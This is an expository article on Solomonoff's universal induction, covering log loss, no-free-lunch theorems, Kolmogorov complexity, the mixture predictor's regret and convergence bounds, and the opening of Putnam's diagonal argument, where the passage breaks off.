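# Universal induction and Solomonoff prediction as a standard for learners that face any environment

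## The problem of predicting bits from an unknown source

Universal induction is a theory of how to predict data without knowing in advance what kind of process produces them. The American researcher Ray Solomonoff began developing it around 1960, drawing on probability theory and the theory of computation. Its central object is an idealised predictor named after him. Researchers in machine learning, statistics and the philosophy of science use this predictor as a standard for judging actual learners, but they disagree about how good a standard it is.

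An engineer can judge a spam filter by the share of messages it sorts correctly, because the filter has one job and a sample of ordinary mail is easy to collect. A learner with no fixed environment has no such sample, so it needs a more general standard. It might meet weather records, the digits of π, English prose or coin flips, and a rule that works on one of these may fail on another. Defining success for such a learner requires a common form for all these problems, a way of scoring, and a decision about which environments count and how much. The form and the scoring are fairly uncontroversial, and most of the difficulty lies in the decision about environments.

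### Sources, predictors and loss

The problem is usually posed for a stream of bits that arrives one bit at a time. A source is whatever produces the stream. Formally, it is a probability distribution over infinite bit sequences, specified by the probability P(x), for every finite string x, that the stream begins with x. The empty string must have probability 1, and P(x0) + P(x1) must equal P(x), since a stream that begins with x must continue with a 0 or a 1. A fair coin gives every string of length t the probability 2^(−t). A deterministic source puts all its probability on one sequence, such as the binary digits of π.

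A predictor is a rule that turns the bits seen so far into probabilities for the next bit. Sterkenburg (2026) notes in *Solomonoff Induction* that predictors and sources correspond to each other. Multiplying a predictor's successive probabilities yields a distribution over sequences, and dividing P(x1) by P(x) turns a distribution back into a predictor by giving the probability that 1 follows x.

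*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) shows how to rewrite other learning problems as sequence prediction. To classify an object, one writes each past object followed by its class, appends the new object, and predicts what comes next. To fit a curve, one does the same with inputs and their values. This does not give an explicit formula for the curve, but one can get its value at any point by appending that point. Text, images and measurements can all be encoded as bits.

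The usual score for a predictor is log loss, which is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to the bit that occurred. Unlike a count of wrong guesses, log loss reflects how confident each guess was. A probability of 1/2 gives a loss of one bit, and a probability of 1/4 gives a loss of two. The loss is close to zero when the predictor was nearly certain of the right bit, but a predictor that gave probability zero to the bit that occurred has infinite cumulative loss from then on. Since logarithms turn products into sums, the cumulative loss over a string x equals −log₂ of the probability that the predictor gave to x as a whole.

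A predictor can have a high loss because the sequence is inherently hard to predict. Even with the correct probabilities, it loses one bit on each flip of a fair coin. Much of the theory therefore uses regret, the extra cumulative loss of one predictor compared with another on the same sequence. If the two predictors give the string x the probabilities P(x) and Q(x), the regret of the first against the second is log₂(Q(x)/P(x)). According to *On the Minimax Regret of Sequential Probability Assignment via Square-Root Entropy* (2025), the same problem has a long history in data compression, gambling and investment, and also arises in training large language models, where the objective is a low log loss on the next token.

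### Why good prediction is short coding

A predictor can apply Laplace's rule of succession to the four-bit string 1111. After n bits, k of them 1s, the rule assigns a probability of (k+1)/(n+2) to the next bit being a 1.

| Bit | Probability given to it | Log loss in bits |
|---|---|---|
| first 1 | 1/2 | 1.00 |
| second 1 | 2/3 | 0.58 |
| third 1 | 3/4 | 0.42 |
| fourth 1 | 4/5 | 0.32 |
| whole string | 1/5 | 2.32 |

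A predictor that always assigns probability 1/2 to the next bit has a loss of 4 bits on this string, so Laplace's rule is 1.68 bits better. If the last bit had been a 0, Laplace's rule would have given the string a probability of 1/20, for a loss of 4.32 bits, slightly more than the fixed predictor's 4 bits.

These losses also correspond to compressed file sizes. An arithmetic coder starts with the interval from 0 to 1. At each bit, it divides the current interval in proportion to the predictor's probabilities and keeps the part assigned to the bit that occurred. The width of the final interval equals the probability of the whole string, and the coder writes just enough binary digits to specify a region inside that interval. If the upper part always belongs to 1, the interval for 1111 runs from 0.8 to 1, and the digits 111 are enough because every binary fraction that begins 0.111 lies between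 0.875 and 1. The interval for 1110 runs from 0.75 to 0.8, and the coder needs five digits, 11000. Storing either string uncompressed takes four digits.

A decoder that runs the same predictor can repeat the divisions and recover the string. Rounding adds less than two bits, however long the string, which is why *Compress and Control* (2014) gives the length of the codeword as "essentially" −log₂ of the string's probability. Conversely, given a code in which no codeword is the beginning of another, we can assign each string the probability 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is the length of its codeword, and Kraft's inequality guarantees that these probabilities add up to no more than 1. *Test-Time Steering for Lossless Text Compression via Weighted Product of Experts* (2025) accordingly treats lossless compression as the problem of designing a distribution as close as possible to the true one. *Alpha-NML Universal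 Predictors* (2022) interprets regret as the number of extra bits a code uses on a string compared with the best code for that source.

### Why averaging over all sequences fails

If we try to be fair to all environments by averaging a predictor's error rate over every possible sequence, with equal weight for each, every predictor gets the same result. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates this with a small example. Someone eats oatmeal on three mornings and tries to guess each time, from the earlier mornings alone, whether it will be tasty. There are eight possible histories and 128 possible rules for guessing. Every rule is right on all three mornings in one history, wrong on all three in another, wrong once in three histories, and wrong twice in the remaining three. The average error is therefore one half for every rule, whether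 the rule expects the past to continue, expects the opposite, or ignores the past altogether. This happens because, whatever has happened so far, half of the histories still possible continue one way and half the other.

David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer proved general results of this type in the 1990s, now known as no-free-lunch theorems. More data does not help. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, consider functions that map the integers 0 to 18 to the same range. Suppose a learner has seen that f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11. About 288 quintillion functions fit these observations, and they are split equally among the nineteen possible values of f(0), with about 15 quintillion for each. Most people would guess that f(x) = x, which gives f(0) = 0. The data give no reason to prefer this function to x + (x−4)(x−8)(x−11),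 with arithmetic modulo 19, which also fits all three observations but gives f(0) = 9.

Experience with earlier problems cannot by itself teach a learner which functions to expect, because learning from a series of problems is itself a learning problem. Ebtekar and his co-authors show that the same counting argument applies to it. In their toy model of evolution, each creature computes one fixed function and survives a day only if its function gives the right value for that day's input. If the first creatures are a uniform sample of all functions, then those that survive three days do no better than chance on the fourth. Selection can't improve later predictions unless the initial population is already biased in favour of some functions.

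Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that the theorems concern the number of mistakes and need not hold for other measures of error. The result does change under log loss. If 0 and 1 are equally likely and a predictor gives probability p to a 1, its average loss is −½log₂ p − ½log₂(1−p), which has its minimum of one bit at p = 1/2. The equal-weight average therefore does rank predictors by log loss, and the best is the one that always gives probability 1/2 and never learns anything. Over the sixteen strings of four bits, Laplace's rule has an average total loss of 4.29 bits, compared with 4 for the predictor that always gives 1/2, and its loss is lower only on 0000 and 1111.

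This supports a criticism that Sterkenburg and Grünwald take from earlier writers, that giving every sequence equal weight amounts to assuming a world in which nobody can learn. Wolpert answered that anyone who prefers other weights must formally justify them. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that Wolpert must do the same for the equal weights, and even for the assumption that learning problems follow any distribution at all. Their reply seems stronger. But who has the burden of proof matters little for choosing a standard, because an average that can't give credit for learning is no use for comparing learners.

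A weaker result holds without any weights. Every learning rule that takes only data as input does badly in some situation where another rule does well. Sterkenburg and Grünwald conclude that every such rule has an inductive bias, meaning assumptions that make it succeed on some sources and fail on others. Belot (2020), in *Absolutely No Free Lunches!*, proves results of this kind for infinite bit sequences. In the simplest case, a method succeeds on countably many sequences and fails on uncountably many. One such method names the next bit outright and succeeds if it eventually stops making mistakes. After the last mistake, its predictions determine the rest of the sequence, so each sequence it succeeds on is fixed by a finite beginning, and there are only countably many of those. Belot also shows that no method dominates all the others in its range of success.

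### What a standard can rest on instead

One alternative is to put weights on sources instead of sequences. Laplace's rule does this by treating every possible bias of a coin as equally likely. It therefore gives 1111 a probability of 1/5, where equal weights on the sequences would give 1/16. In *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) explain in similar terms that Solomonoff's method is consistent with the no-free-lunch theorems because it does not treat all problems as equally likely. With this approach, somebody has to choose the weights and defend the choice.

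One can also restrict the class of sources and require success on every member. The most important class in this field contains the sources whose probabilities a computer program can calculate. It is very wide, but it is still a restriction. Sterkenburg remarks that treating it as no restriction means holding that nature only ever produces computable patterns, and that this view is hard to evaluate.

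Regret avoids the need for assumptions about the source, because it compares a predictor with its rivals on whatever sequence turns up. The class of rivals must be limited, however. For any string, some clairvoyant predictor gives each bit probability 1 and has no loss, so regret against the best conceivable predictor is the same as loss. Ebtekar and his co-authors argue that a learner need not worry about losing to a clairvoyant method that nobody could implement. Sterkenburg considers the computable predictors as the natural set of rivals, because people can only build predictors that run as programs. One would then want a guarantee that the predictor succeeds whenever some program can. Hans Reichenbach, a twentieth-century philosopher of science, had hoped to defend induction in a similar way.

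In *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009*, Gács and Vitányi (2011) treat restricting the sources and comparing the formula with other methods as the two possible ways to justify a prediction formula. Solomonoff's theory uses both and also weights sources by the length of their programs. All of this requires a precise notion of a program.

### Turing machines and Kolmogorov complexity

A Turing machine is a mathematical model of a computer that Alan Turing introduced in the 1930s. It has a finite table of instructions and an unlimited tape divided into cells. At each step it reads the symbol in one cell, writes a symbol there, moves one cell left or right, and goes on to another instruction. Nobody has found a step-by-step calculation that a Turing machine cannot perform, and the Church–Turing thesis holds that there is none. A computable function is one that some Turing machine calculates. Some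 machines run forever on some inputs, and Turing proved that no program can determine, for every machine and input, whether the machine will halt.

A universal Turing machine can imitate any other Turing machine. It takes a description of a machine followed by that machine's input, and produces the output that machine would have produced. It is similar to an ordinary computer with an interpreter for each programming language. For endless sequences, researchers use a variant called the monotone machine, which reads a stream of input bits and writes a stream of output bits that it can never erase. A monotone machine that takes coin flips as its input is itself a source of bits.

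The Kolmogorov complexity of an object, written K, is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it on a fixed universal machine, called the reference machine. A string of a million 0s has low complexity because a short loop prints it. The first million binary digits of π also have low complexity, although they look patternless. A million coin flips almost certainly have a complexity close to a million, because the only way to produce them is to list them. The complexity of a source is the length of the shortest program that calculates its probabilities. Many results use the prefix version of K, in which no valid program is the beginning of another. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) explains that, by Kraft's inequality, the sum of 2^(−K) over all strings is then at most 1, whereas with the plain version it diverges.

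The invariance theorem states that changing the reference machine changes the complexity K of a string by at most a constant that does not depend on the string. If an interpreter for machine V can be written in c bits on machine U, then any program for V runs on U with the interpreter placed in front of it. The complexity of a string on U therefore exceeds its complexity on V by at most c. The same argument holds in the other direction with another constant. Both constants can be large, though, compared with the complexity of a short string.

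No program can compute K for every string. To confirm that a program is the shortest one that produces a string, one would have to show that no shorter program produces it, and the halting problem rules out a general method for doing this. A search can only find upper bounds on K, which improve over time.

Regular strings are rare, as a simple count shows. Fewer than 2^(n−k+1) programs have at most n−k bits, and there are 2^n strings of n bits, so at most a fraction 2^(1−k) of the strings have a program at least k bits shorter than themselves. For k = 20, that is at most about one string in half a million. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* (Goldblum et al., 2023) connects this count with the no-free-lunch theorems. If all strings of a given length get equal weight, almost all of the weight falls on strings with no pattern to learn. The paper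 argues that the theorems' practical importance therefore depends on how real problems are distributed and how well a learner's bias matches them.

### How the theory began

Solomonoff came to these ideas through prediction. Gács and Vitányi relate that he studied physics at the University of Chicago and took courses there with Rudolf Carnap, a philosopher who was trying to found induction on logic. In 1956 he spent the summer at the Dartmouth workshop that gave artificial intelligence its name. John McCarthy, one of the organisers, suggested there that every mathematical problem has the form "given a machine and a desired output, find the input". Solomonoff objected that continuing a sequence does not fit this form. McCarthy replied that if one saw a machine produce the known part of a sequence and then carry on, its continuation would seem a reasonable extrapolation. The discussion ended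 without a way to choose among the many machines that produce the same known part but continue it differently.

In a 1960 report for Zator, a small research company, Solomonoff proposed assigning a probability of 2^(−n) to a sequence whose shortest program on a general-purpose computer is n bits long. He followed it with a two-part article in 1964. In *Abstracts of Selected Publications*, he describes the first part as setting out four models of induction with "few rigorous results". The second part applied the models to particular problems, including the tosses of a biased coin, for which Solomonoff recovered Laplace's rule of succession.

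Andrei Kolmogorov reached the same measure of complexity independently in 1963 and 1964, through his interest in information and randomness. Gregory Chaitin also invented it. The measure is named after Kolmogorov, although Solomonoff found it first. In *A General System for Machine Learning*, Vitányi calls it a side product of Solomonoff's approach to induction. Gács and Vitányi write that Solomonoff's publications received little attention until Kolmogorov began citing them in 1968.

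The 1960 proposal had technical faults, most obviously that the weights 2^(−n) add up to infinity over all binary strings. Kolmogorov's student Leonid Levin gave the theory its present form in 1970 and 1971, using monotone machines. Solomonoff welcomed Levin's version but continued to argue for one correction. Some programs stop producing output, so the probabilities of the two possible next bits can add up to less than one, and he wanted them rescaled to add up to one. In 1978 he used Levin's work to prove the convergence theorem behind the predictor's reputation. For any source with computable probabilities, the predictor's expected total squared error has a finite bound.

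### Watching and acting

The learner here only observes. The probability it gives to the next bit has no influence on that bit, so two predictors can face the same sequence, which makes regret meaningful. An agent that acts, however, affects what it observes later. Two agents placed in the same environment may soon observe different data, and one early mistake can prevent everything that would otherwise have followed. Rathmanner and Hutter suggest that optimal intelligence may be just optimal inference combined with optimal decisions. Even if that is right, guarantees about prediction do not carry over to action without further argument.

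The evidence about universal prediction comes from proofs, philosophical arguments and experiments. Proofs establish what the ideal predictor achieves and what no program can achieve. They cover every sequence within their assumptions, but nobody can run the ideal predictor. Philosophical arguments bear on whether it deserves to be a standard. Tests built from small programs and experiments that train neural networks on the output of random programs both measure real systems, but the experimenters chose the sources. Compressing real text, images and sound avoids that artificiality, but nobody knows the true source of such data or how low the loss could go.

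## What is proved about the ideal predictor

The Solomonoff predictor is a weighted average of other predictors. Most theorems about it depend on one simple property of such averages, which can be seen with just three predictors.

### A mixture of three sources

A mixture predictor starts from a list of candidate sources and gives each one a positive weight, so that the weights add up to at most 1. If w(S) is the weight of candidate S, the mixture gives a string x the probability

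M(x) = sum over all candidates S of w(S) · S(x)

and predicts that a 1 will follow x with probability M(x1)/M(x). The weights express how plausible each candidate seems before any data arrive.

Suppose the candidates are a fair coin with weight 1/2, a source that produces only 1s with weight 3/8, and a source that alternates 101010… with weight 1/8. The table shows what happens if the stream begins 1010.

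| Bit | Weight of the coin | Weight of all ones | Weight of alternation | Mixture's probability for this bit | Log loss in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| first: 1 | 0.500 | 0.375 | 0.125 | 0.750 | 0.42 |
| second: 0 | 0.333 | 0.500 | 0.167 | 0.333 | 1.58 |
| third: 1 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.750 | 0.42 |
| fourth: 0 | 0.333 | 0 | 0.667 | 0.833 | 0.26 |
| fifth, if it is a 1 | 0.200 | 0 | 0.800 | 0.900 | |

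Bayes' rule updates the weights from row to row. It multiplies each candidate's weight by the probability that the candidate gave to the bit that occurred, then divides by the mixture's probability for that bit so that the weights again add up to 1. Marcus Hutter's *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet* shows that averaging the candidates' next-bit predictions with these updated weights gives the same result as the formula for M(x).

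The second bit is a 0, which the all-ones source gave probability 0, so that source's weight falls to zero. The coin is never ruled out, but it loses weight to the alternating source because it gives each new bit probability 1/2, while the alternating source gives each one probability 1. After four bits the alternating source has a weight of 0.8 and the coin 0.2, so the mixture expects a 1 with probability 0.8 + 0.2 × 1/2 = 0.9. The mixture's total loss over the four bits is 2.68 bits.

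### Dominance and the regret bound

M(x) is a sum of terms that are never negative, so it is at least as large as any one of them. This property, dominance, leads to a bound on regret in two lines:

M(x) ≥ w(S) · S(x)

−log₂ M(x) ≤ −log₂ S(x) + log₂(1/w(S))

The left side of the second line is the mixture's cumulative loss on x, and the first term on the right is the loss of candidate S. The regret against S is therefore at most log₂(1/w(S)) bits. This bound holds for strings of any length, with no assumption about where they came from.

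In the example, the alternating source has weight 1/8 and no loss on its own sequence, so the mixture can never lose more than 3 bits on 101010…, however long the sequence runs. After four digits it has lost 2.68 bits. The bound can also be exact. Only the coin, among the three candidates, can produce 1101, and the mixture loses 5 bits on that string, exactly one more than the coin.

For candidates that produce a single fixed sequence, the bound also limits the number of wrong guesses. Whenever the mixture gives the wrong bit the higher probability, it gives the right one at most 1/2, so its loss is at least one bit. It therefore makes at most log₂(1/w) mistakes. For the alternating source, the limit is three mistakes, and the mixture makes only one, at the second bit. Hutter shows that no predictor can improve on this limit in general. His example uses 2^n sequences, one for each possible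 beginning of n bits. For any deterministic predictor, one of these sequences contradicts all of its first n guesses, and if the sequences have equal weights, the limit is exactly n.

Laplace's rule of succession is also a mixture, but it gives no single coin bias a positive weight, so the constant bound does not apply. It gives n 1s in a row the probability 1/(n+1), so its loss on such a sequence grows without limit, reaching about 20 bits after a million 1s. Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, connects this with an old problem in the philosophy of science. However many black ravens someone has seen, Laplace's rule gives probability zero to the hypothesis that all future ravens will be black. If the weight is instead split equally between Laplace's rule and a source that produces only 1s, the hypothesis has probability (n+1)/(n+2) after n black ravens.

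### From three sources to all programs

The weights 1/2, 3/8 and 1/8 can come from a monotone machine whose input is a series of coin flips, written as 0s and 1s. If the first flip is 0, the machine copies all later flips to its output. If the flips begin with 10 or 111, it prints 1s forever, and if they begin with 110, it prints 101010 and so on forever. It therefore copies with probability 1/2, prints only 1s with probability 1/4 + 1/8 = 3/8, and alternates with probability 1/8. The probability that its output begins with x equals M(x) in the example.

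Solomonoff's definition puts a universal machine in place of this toy. M(x) is the probability that the machine's output begins with x when its input consists of fair coin flips. An input that begins with a particular program of ℓ bits has probability 2^(−ℓ), so

M(x) = sum of 2^(−ℓ(p)) over all minimal programs p whose output begins with x

where ℓ(p) is the length of p. As Solomonoff (2003), in *Three Kinds of Probabilistic Induction*, explains, a program counts as minimal if dropping its last bit leaves a program whose output does not begin with x. Otherwise the sum would count the same inputs more than once. On the toy machine the minimal programs for the string 1 are 01, 10, 110 and 111, with a total probability of 3/4.

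This definition spreads weight equally over input streams, not over the sequences they produce. Hutter points out that passing the uniform distribution through a universal machine removes the obstacle behind the no-free-lunch theorems, because many more input streams produce a regular output than produce any particular irregular output of the same length.

Not every program prints forever. Suppose the toy machine, after reading 111, prints a single 1 and then keeps calculating without printing anything more. The output then begins with 1 with probability 3/4, with 10 with probability 1/4, and with 11 with probability 3/8. The last two probabilities add up to 5/8, which is 1/8 less than 3/4, because the program 111 never prints a second bit. A probability assignment in which M(x0) + M(x1) may be less than M(x) is called a semimeasure.

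The programs that stop cannot all be removed, because the halting problem means no general method can find them. For a similar reason, as Hutter explains, no program can list exactly the sources with computable probabilities. Levin's solution was to admit every source that a monotone machine can generate from random input, including those whose output may stop. A program can list these, because it can list the machines. It can also approximate M(x) from below, by running all programs in parallel and adding 2^(−ℓ) each time a minimal program of length ℓ has printed x. The estimate never decreases and tends to M(x), but M is not computable.

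On the altered toy machine, the probabilities after a first 1 are 1/3 for a 0 and 1/2 for a 1. The rescaling that Solomonoff preferred changes them to 2/5 and 3/5. Rescaling never lowers the probability of a string, so dominance still holds. Solomonoff argued that rescaling also allows a smaller constant in the convergence theorem, and he credited Péter Gács with a proof that the theorem holds without rescaling.

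A second definition of M, like the three-source example, is a mixture, here of all sources on Levin's list, with each source S given the weight 2^(−K(S)). This mixture agrees with the random-program definition up to a constant factor. The universal machine's input begins with a description of the machine to imitate. A description of d bits appears with probability 2^(−d), so the random-program M is a weighted average of all the sources on the list and dominates each of them. The mixture is also on the list, because a machine can generate it, so each of the two dominates the other. Sterkenburg presents a stronger result, a representation theorem by which the universal machines and the mixtures with computable weights yield exactly the same class of semimeasures.

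Hutter calls it a "positive surprise" that averaging over deterministic programs is enough. Random sources don't need separate terms in the sum, because they are averages of deterministic ones. On the toy machine, the fair coin is the average of all programs that begin with 0 and copy what follows.

For every source P with computable probabilities, dominance now takes the form

M(x) ≥ c · 2^(−K(P)) · P(x)

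where the constant c depends on the reference machine but not on x. The regret of the Solomonoff predictor against any computable predictor is thus at most the length of that predictor's shortest program, plus a constant. If the program has 100 bits, the extra loss is at most about 100 bits over the entire future.

### Solomonoff's convergence theorem

The regret bound compares cumulative losses. Solomonoff's theorem of 1978 concerns the probabilities themselves. Suppose that a source P with computable probabilities produces the stream. At each step, let p be the true probability that the next bit is a 1, given the bits so far, and let q be the probability that the Solomonoff predictor gives it. Then

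expected sum over all steps of (p − q)² ≤ (ln 2 / 2) · K(P) + a constant

The expectation is an average over the streams P can produce. For a source with a 100-bit program, the total is at most about 34.7, apart from the constant.

The proof starts from dominance. If P has weight w in the mixture M, then P(x)/M(x) is at most 1/w for every string x, so ln(P(x)/M(x)) is at most ln(1/w). The average of this logarithm over strings of length n drawn from P is therefore also at most ln(1/w). This average is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between P and M, which is the expected regret of M against the true source P in natural-logarithm units.

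The divergence splits into one term per bit, because the probability of a string is the product of the conditional probabilities of its bits. If the predictor's two probabilities add up to 1, the term for a single step is

d = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

which is zero when q = p and positive otherwise. If some probability is missing, the predictor gives a 0 less than 1 − q, and the term is larger still.

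By a version of Pinsker's inequality, d is at least twice the squared error, 2(p − q)². Both quantities are zero when q = p. As q moves away from a fixed p, d changes at the rate (q − p)/(q(1 − q)) and 2(p − q)² changes at the rate 4(q − p). Since q(1 − q) is never more than 1/4, d grows at least as fast in either direction. For example, when p = 0.5 and q = 0.75, d is 0.144 and 2(p − q)² is 0.125.

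Summed over all steps, twice the expected squared error is at most ln(1/w). If the weight w is 2^(−K(P)), then ln(1/w) = K(P) ln 2, and dividing by two gives the theorem. For larger alphabets, Hutter adds the squared errors for all possible next symbols. For bits this counts every error twice, so the factor 1/2 disappears from the bound.

Suppose the true source in the three-source mixture is the fair coin, so the stream is random. The coin's weight is 1/2, so the expected sum of squared errors is at most (ln 2)/2, or about 0.35. Averaging over all possible beginnings of the stream gives an actual value of about 0.22, most of which comes from the first few bits. The error would approach 1/2 during a long run of 1s, but a fair coin seldom produces one.

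A finite total means large errors must become rare. An error of at least 0.1 adds at least 0.01 to the total, so with a 100-bit source the expected number of such errors is at most about 3,466, even in an infinite stream. The guarantee is modest for short streams and becomes stronger as the stream gets longer.

The total error is also unlikely to be much larger than the bound on its expected value. *On Semimeasures Predicting Martin-Löf Random Sequences* (Hutter and Muchnik, 2007) measures the error at each step by the squared Hellinger distance, which is the sum of the squared differences between the square roots of the predicted and true probabilities. The chance that the total of these distances over all steps exceeds ln(1/w) by c or more is at most e^(−c/2). For c = 10, this is less than 0.7%.

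The theorem does not require successive bits to be independent, or the source's behavior to stay the same over time. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues rely on this in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), a theory of agents that learn alongside other learning agents in a constantly changing environment. The predictor's probabilities for longer stretches of the future also converge. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) derives this for Solomonoff induction in a form called strong merging.

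Convergence is weaker for rare events. The theorem guarantees that the difference between p and q goes to zero, but the ratio q/p need not approach 1 for a bit that does not occur. Hutter and Muchnik describe a source that produces a 1 at step n with probability 1/(2n³). With probability about 0.45, the stream consists entirely of 0s. Along that stream, the predictor's probability for a 1 goes to zero so slowly that its ratio to the true probability grows without limit. Someone who bought insurance against a 1 at the predictor's odds would therefore overpay by an ever larger factor. Gács proved that for the bits that do occur, the ratio converges to 1 with probability one.

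### Decisions and other kinds of loss

People often base decisions on forecasts, and the loss from a bad decision need not resemble log loss. Hutter considers someone choosing between an umbrella and sunglasses. The umbrella gives a loss of 0.1 in sunshine and 0.3 in rain, while sunglasses give a loss of 0 in sunshine and 1 in rain. The umbrella has the lower expected loss when the probability of rain exceeds 1/8. A predictor that puts this probability at 0.3 when it is really 0.6 still leads to the right choice, but one that confuses 0.12 with 0.13 leads to the wrong one.

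Suppose that every loss lies between 0 and 1, and that the choices have no influence on the stream. Let L be the expected total loss, over n steps, of someone who knows the true source and always makes the best choice. Someone who relies on the mixture has an expected total loss of at most

L + 2D + 2√(L · D)

where D is the divergence from the convergence proof and is at most ln(1/w). For a 100-bit source D is at most about 69.3. If the informed person loses 10,000 in total, the mixture's user loses at most about 1,800 more, or 18%. If the informed loss is a million, the excess is at most about 16,800, or 1.7%.

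The loss from a single decision based on the mixture is at most √(2d) more than the loss from the best one, where d is the divergence for that step. Over n steps, the total excess is at most √(2nD). Hutter's bound is sharper when the informed person rarely loses, because it depends on L instead of n. It still allows the excess to grow, whereas under log loss the excess stays below a constant. This growth is unavoidable without further assumptions. Hutter constructs a family of slightly biased coins, with a separate bias for each step, on which every deterministic predictor has an excess of at least half the maximum allowed by his corresponding bound for prediction errors.

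A betting game shows how long learning may take. A dealer has two dice, one with two black and four white faces and the other with four black and two white. The dealer chooses which to throw by a fixed rule, such as one based on the digits of π. A $3 bet on the colour returns $5 if it is right. A player who knows the rule wins a third of a dollar per round on average. Hutter shows that a player who follows the mixture has a positive expected total profit after at most 330 · ln 2 · K(P) rounds, or about 22,900 rounds for a 100-bit source. The number is large because each throw is noisy and gives little information about the dealer's rule.

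The mixture is also Pareto optimal, which means that no predictor does at least as well as the mixture on every candidate source and better on at least one. If such a predictor existed, its average loss over the candidates, weighted as in the mixture, would be lower than the mixture's. But this average equals the expected loss on a stream that the mixture generates, and the mixture's choices minimise that expected loss, so no such predictor exists.

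Pareto optimality is a weak distinction, because the proof works for any positive weights, including very strange ones. Hutter accepts this and calls the property a minimal demand on a scheme that aims to be optimal. It also fails for some measures of performance, such as the absolute difference between probabilities. The same averaging argument also limits how much a predictor can improve on the mixture for one source by doing worse on another. If it accepts one extra unit of loss on a complex source with weight 2^(−20), it can reduce its loss on a simpler source with weight 2^(−10) by at most 1/1024 of a unit. If it accepts the extra unit on the simpler source instead, it can reduce its loss on the complex one by up to 1,024 units.

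Hutter also argues for the particular weights 2^(−K). For any other weights v that a short program can calculate or approximate from below, K(P) is at most log₂(1/v(P)) plus a constant, for every source P. The error bounds from 2^(−K) therefore exceed those from v by at most a constant. Hutter concedes that this is something of a bootstrap argument, since it uses simplicity to decide which alternatives to consider.

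### What the theorems leave open

The convergence theorem limits the total error but does not determine when the errors occur, so a long run of successful predictions does not guarantee that the next one will be right. For example, a source that produces a million 0s and then only 1s has a short program, so the predictor's total error on it is small. Yet when the first 1 comes, the predictor will have assigned nearly all the probability to another 0.

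Hutter calculates the probability that the predictor assigns to a 0 after n bits that were all 1s. It is about 2^(−K(n)), up to a constant factor, which is below 1/n for most n but much higher when n has a short description. If each 1 stands for a sunrise, the predictor assigns a higher probability to the sun failing to rise on day 2^20 than on a typical day around the same time. Hutter finds this odd but not absurd, and recalls the software failures that people expected on 1 January 2000. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* states more generally that the probability of a wrong prediction falls more slowly than any computable function with a finite sum, such as 1/n². Solomonoff's remark that the errors in individual bits must decrease faster than 1/n is therefore true of most bits, but the errors can be far larger at positions with short descriptions.

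A different bound helps when the data contain a lot of information about their source. Hutter describes a stream that repeats one image with a complexity of about a million bits. The convergence theorem allows errors in proportion to that complexity, which is useless to someone who has already seen the image. But the error still to come after n observations is at most about (K(P | data) + K(n)) ln 2. Here K(P | data) is the length of the shortest program for the source when the program can read the data so far. After one copy of the image, this length is a small constant.

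The theorem guarantees convergence with probability 1, so the predictor may not converge on some sequences. It would be natural if these were all sequences that do not look like products of the source. Martin-Löf randomness is the standard way to make this precise. A sequence is random in this sense for a source P if the ratio M(x)/P(x) stays below some fixed limit for every initial segment x of the sequence, so that no program can detect a regularity that P does not account for. The set of such sequences has probability 1 under P. Li and Vitányi's textbook on Kolmogorov complexity contained a faulty proof that the predictor converges on all of them.

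Hutter and Muchnik showed that the claim itself is false for some versions of the predictor. With a fair coin as the source, they constructed a random sequence and a semimeasure r. If M is universal, meaning that it dominates every source on Levin's list, then the average of M and r is also universal, because it gives every string at least half the probability that M does. They proved that M and this average cannot both converge to the true probability along the sequence, so at least one universal predictor fails on it.

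They also constructed a mixture that does converge on every random sequence, but it is not universal, and the known bound on its errors is far worse, with a double exponential in the complexity of the source. M's failure to converge on some random sequences hardly matters in practice, since the exceptional sequences for any given source have a combined probability of zero. But it shows that convergence "with probability one" cannot be strengthened to convergence on every random sequence, even though randomness can be defined in terms of M.

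The assumption of a computable source is more serious. Without it, the convergence theorem does not apply, but the regret bound still holds. Hutter concludes that if some computable predictor does well on a source, M does nearly as well, even if the source is incomputable. For example, a coin's bias might be close to 1/2 but be a number that no program can calculate. Over a million tosses, Laplace's rule has an expected regret of at most about 10 bits against the true bias. M's regret exceeds that of Laplace's rule by at most the length of a program for the rule, plus a constant.

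Partly predictable streams are harder. Suppose that every second bit repeats the one before it, while the remaining bits follow no computable pattern. A child would soon notice the repetition, but *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* listed it as unknown whether Solomonoff's predictor would. The regret bound does not settle this, because it limits the total loss and the unpredictable bits keep adding to that. In 2011, Lattimore and colleagues found that the rescaled predictor learns to predict the repeated bits, but the version without rescaling can fail.

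The assumption also fails when the source contains another Solomonoff predictor. Since M is not computable, a stream that depends on such a predictor's output need not have computable probabilities, and the theorem may not apply to either of two predictors that observe each other. The requirement that the true source be among the candidates is called "grain of truth". Meulemans and colleagues satisfy it by enlarging the class of candidates with reflective oracles, a mathematical device that lets the class include worlds containing agents of the same kind.

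## What no computable predictor can do, and what computable ones still guarantee

The Solomonoff predictor has bounded regret against every computable predictor, but it is not computable. No computable predictor can eventually learn every computable pattern, even if it is allowed more errors than the Solomonoff predictor makes. The American philosopher Hilary Putnam published a short proof of this in 1963.

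### Putnam's diagonal argument

Putnam was criticising Carnap's inductive logic, which aimed at a formula for how strongly evidence confirms a hypothesis. *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine* (Sterkenburg, 2018) recounts that Putnam treated such a formula as the design of a "cleverest possible" learning machine and set two conditions for it. The machine must eventually detect any computable pattern, meaning that the probability it gives the correct next bit rises above 1/2 and stays there. It must also be computable, because no one could follow an uncomputable method.

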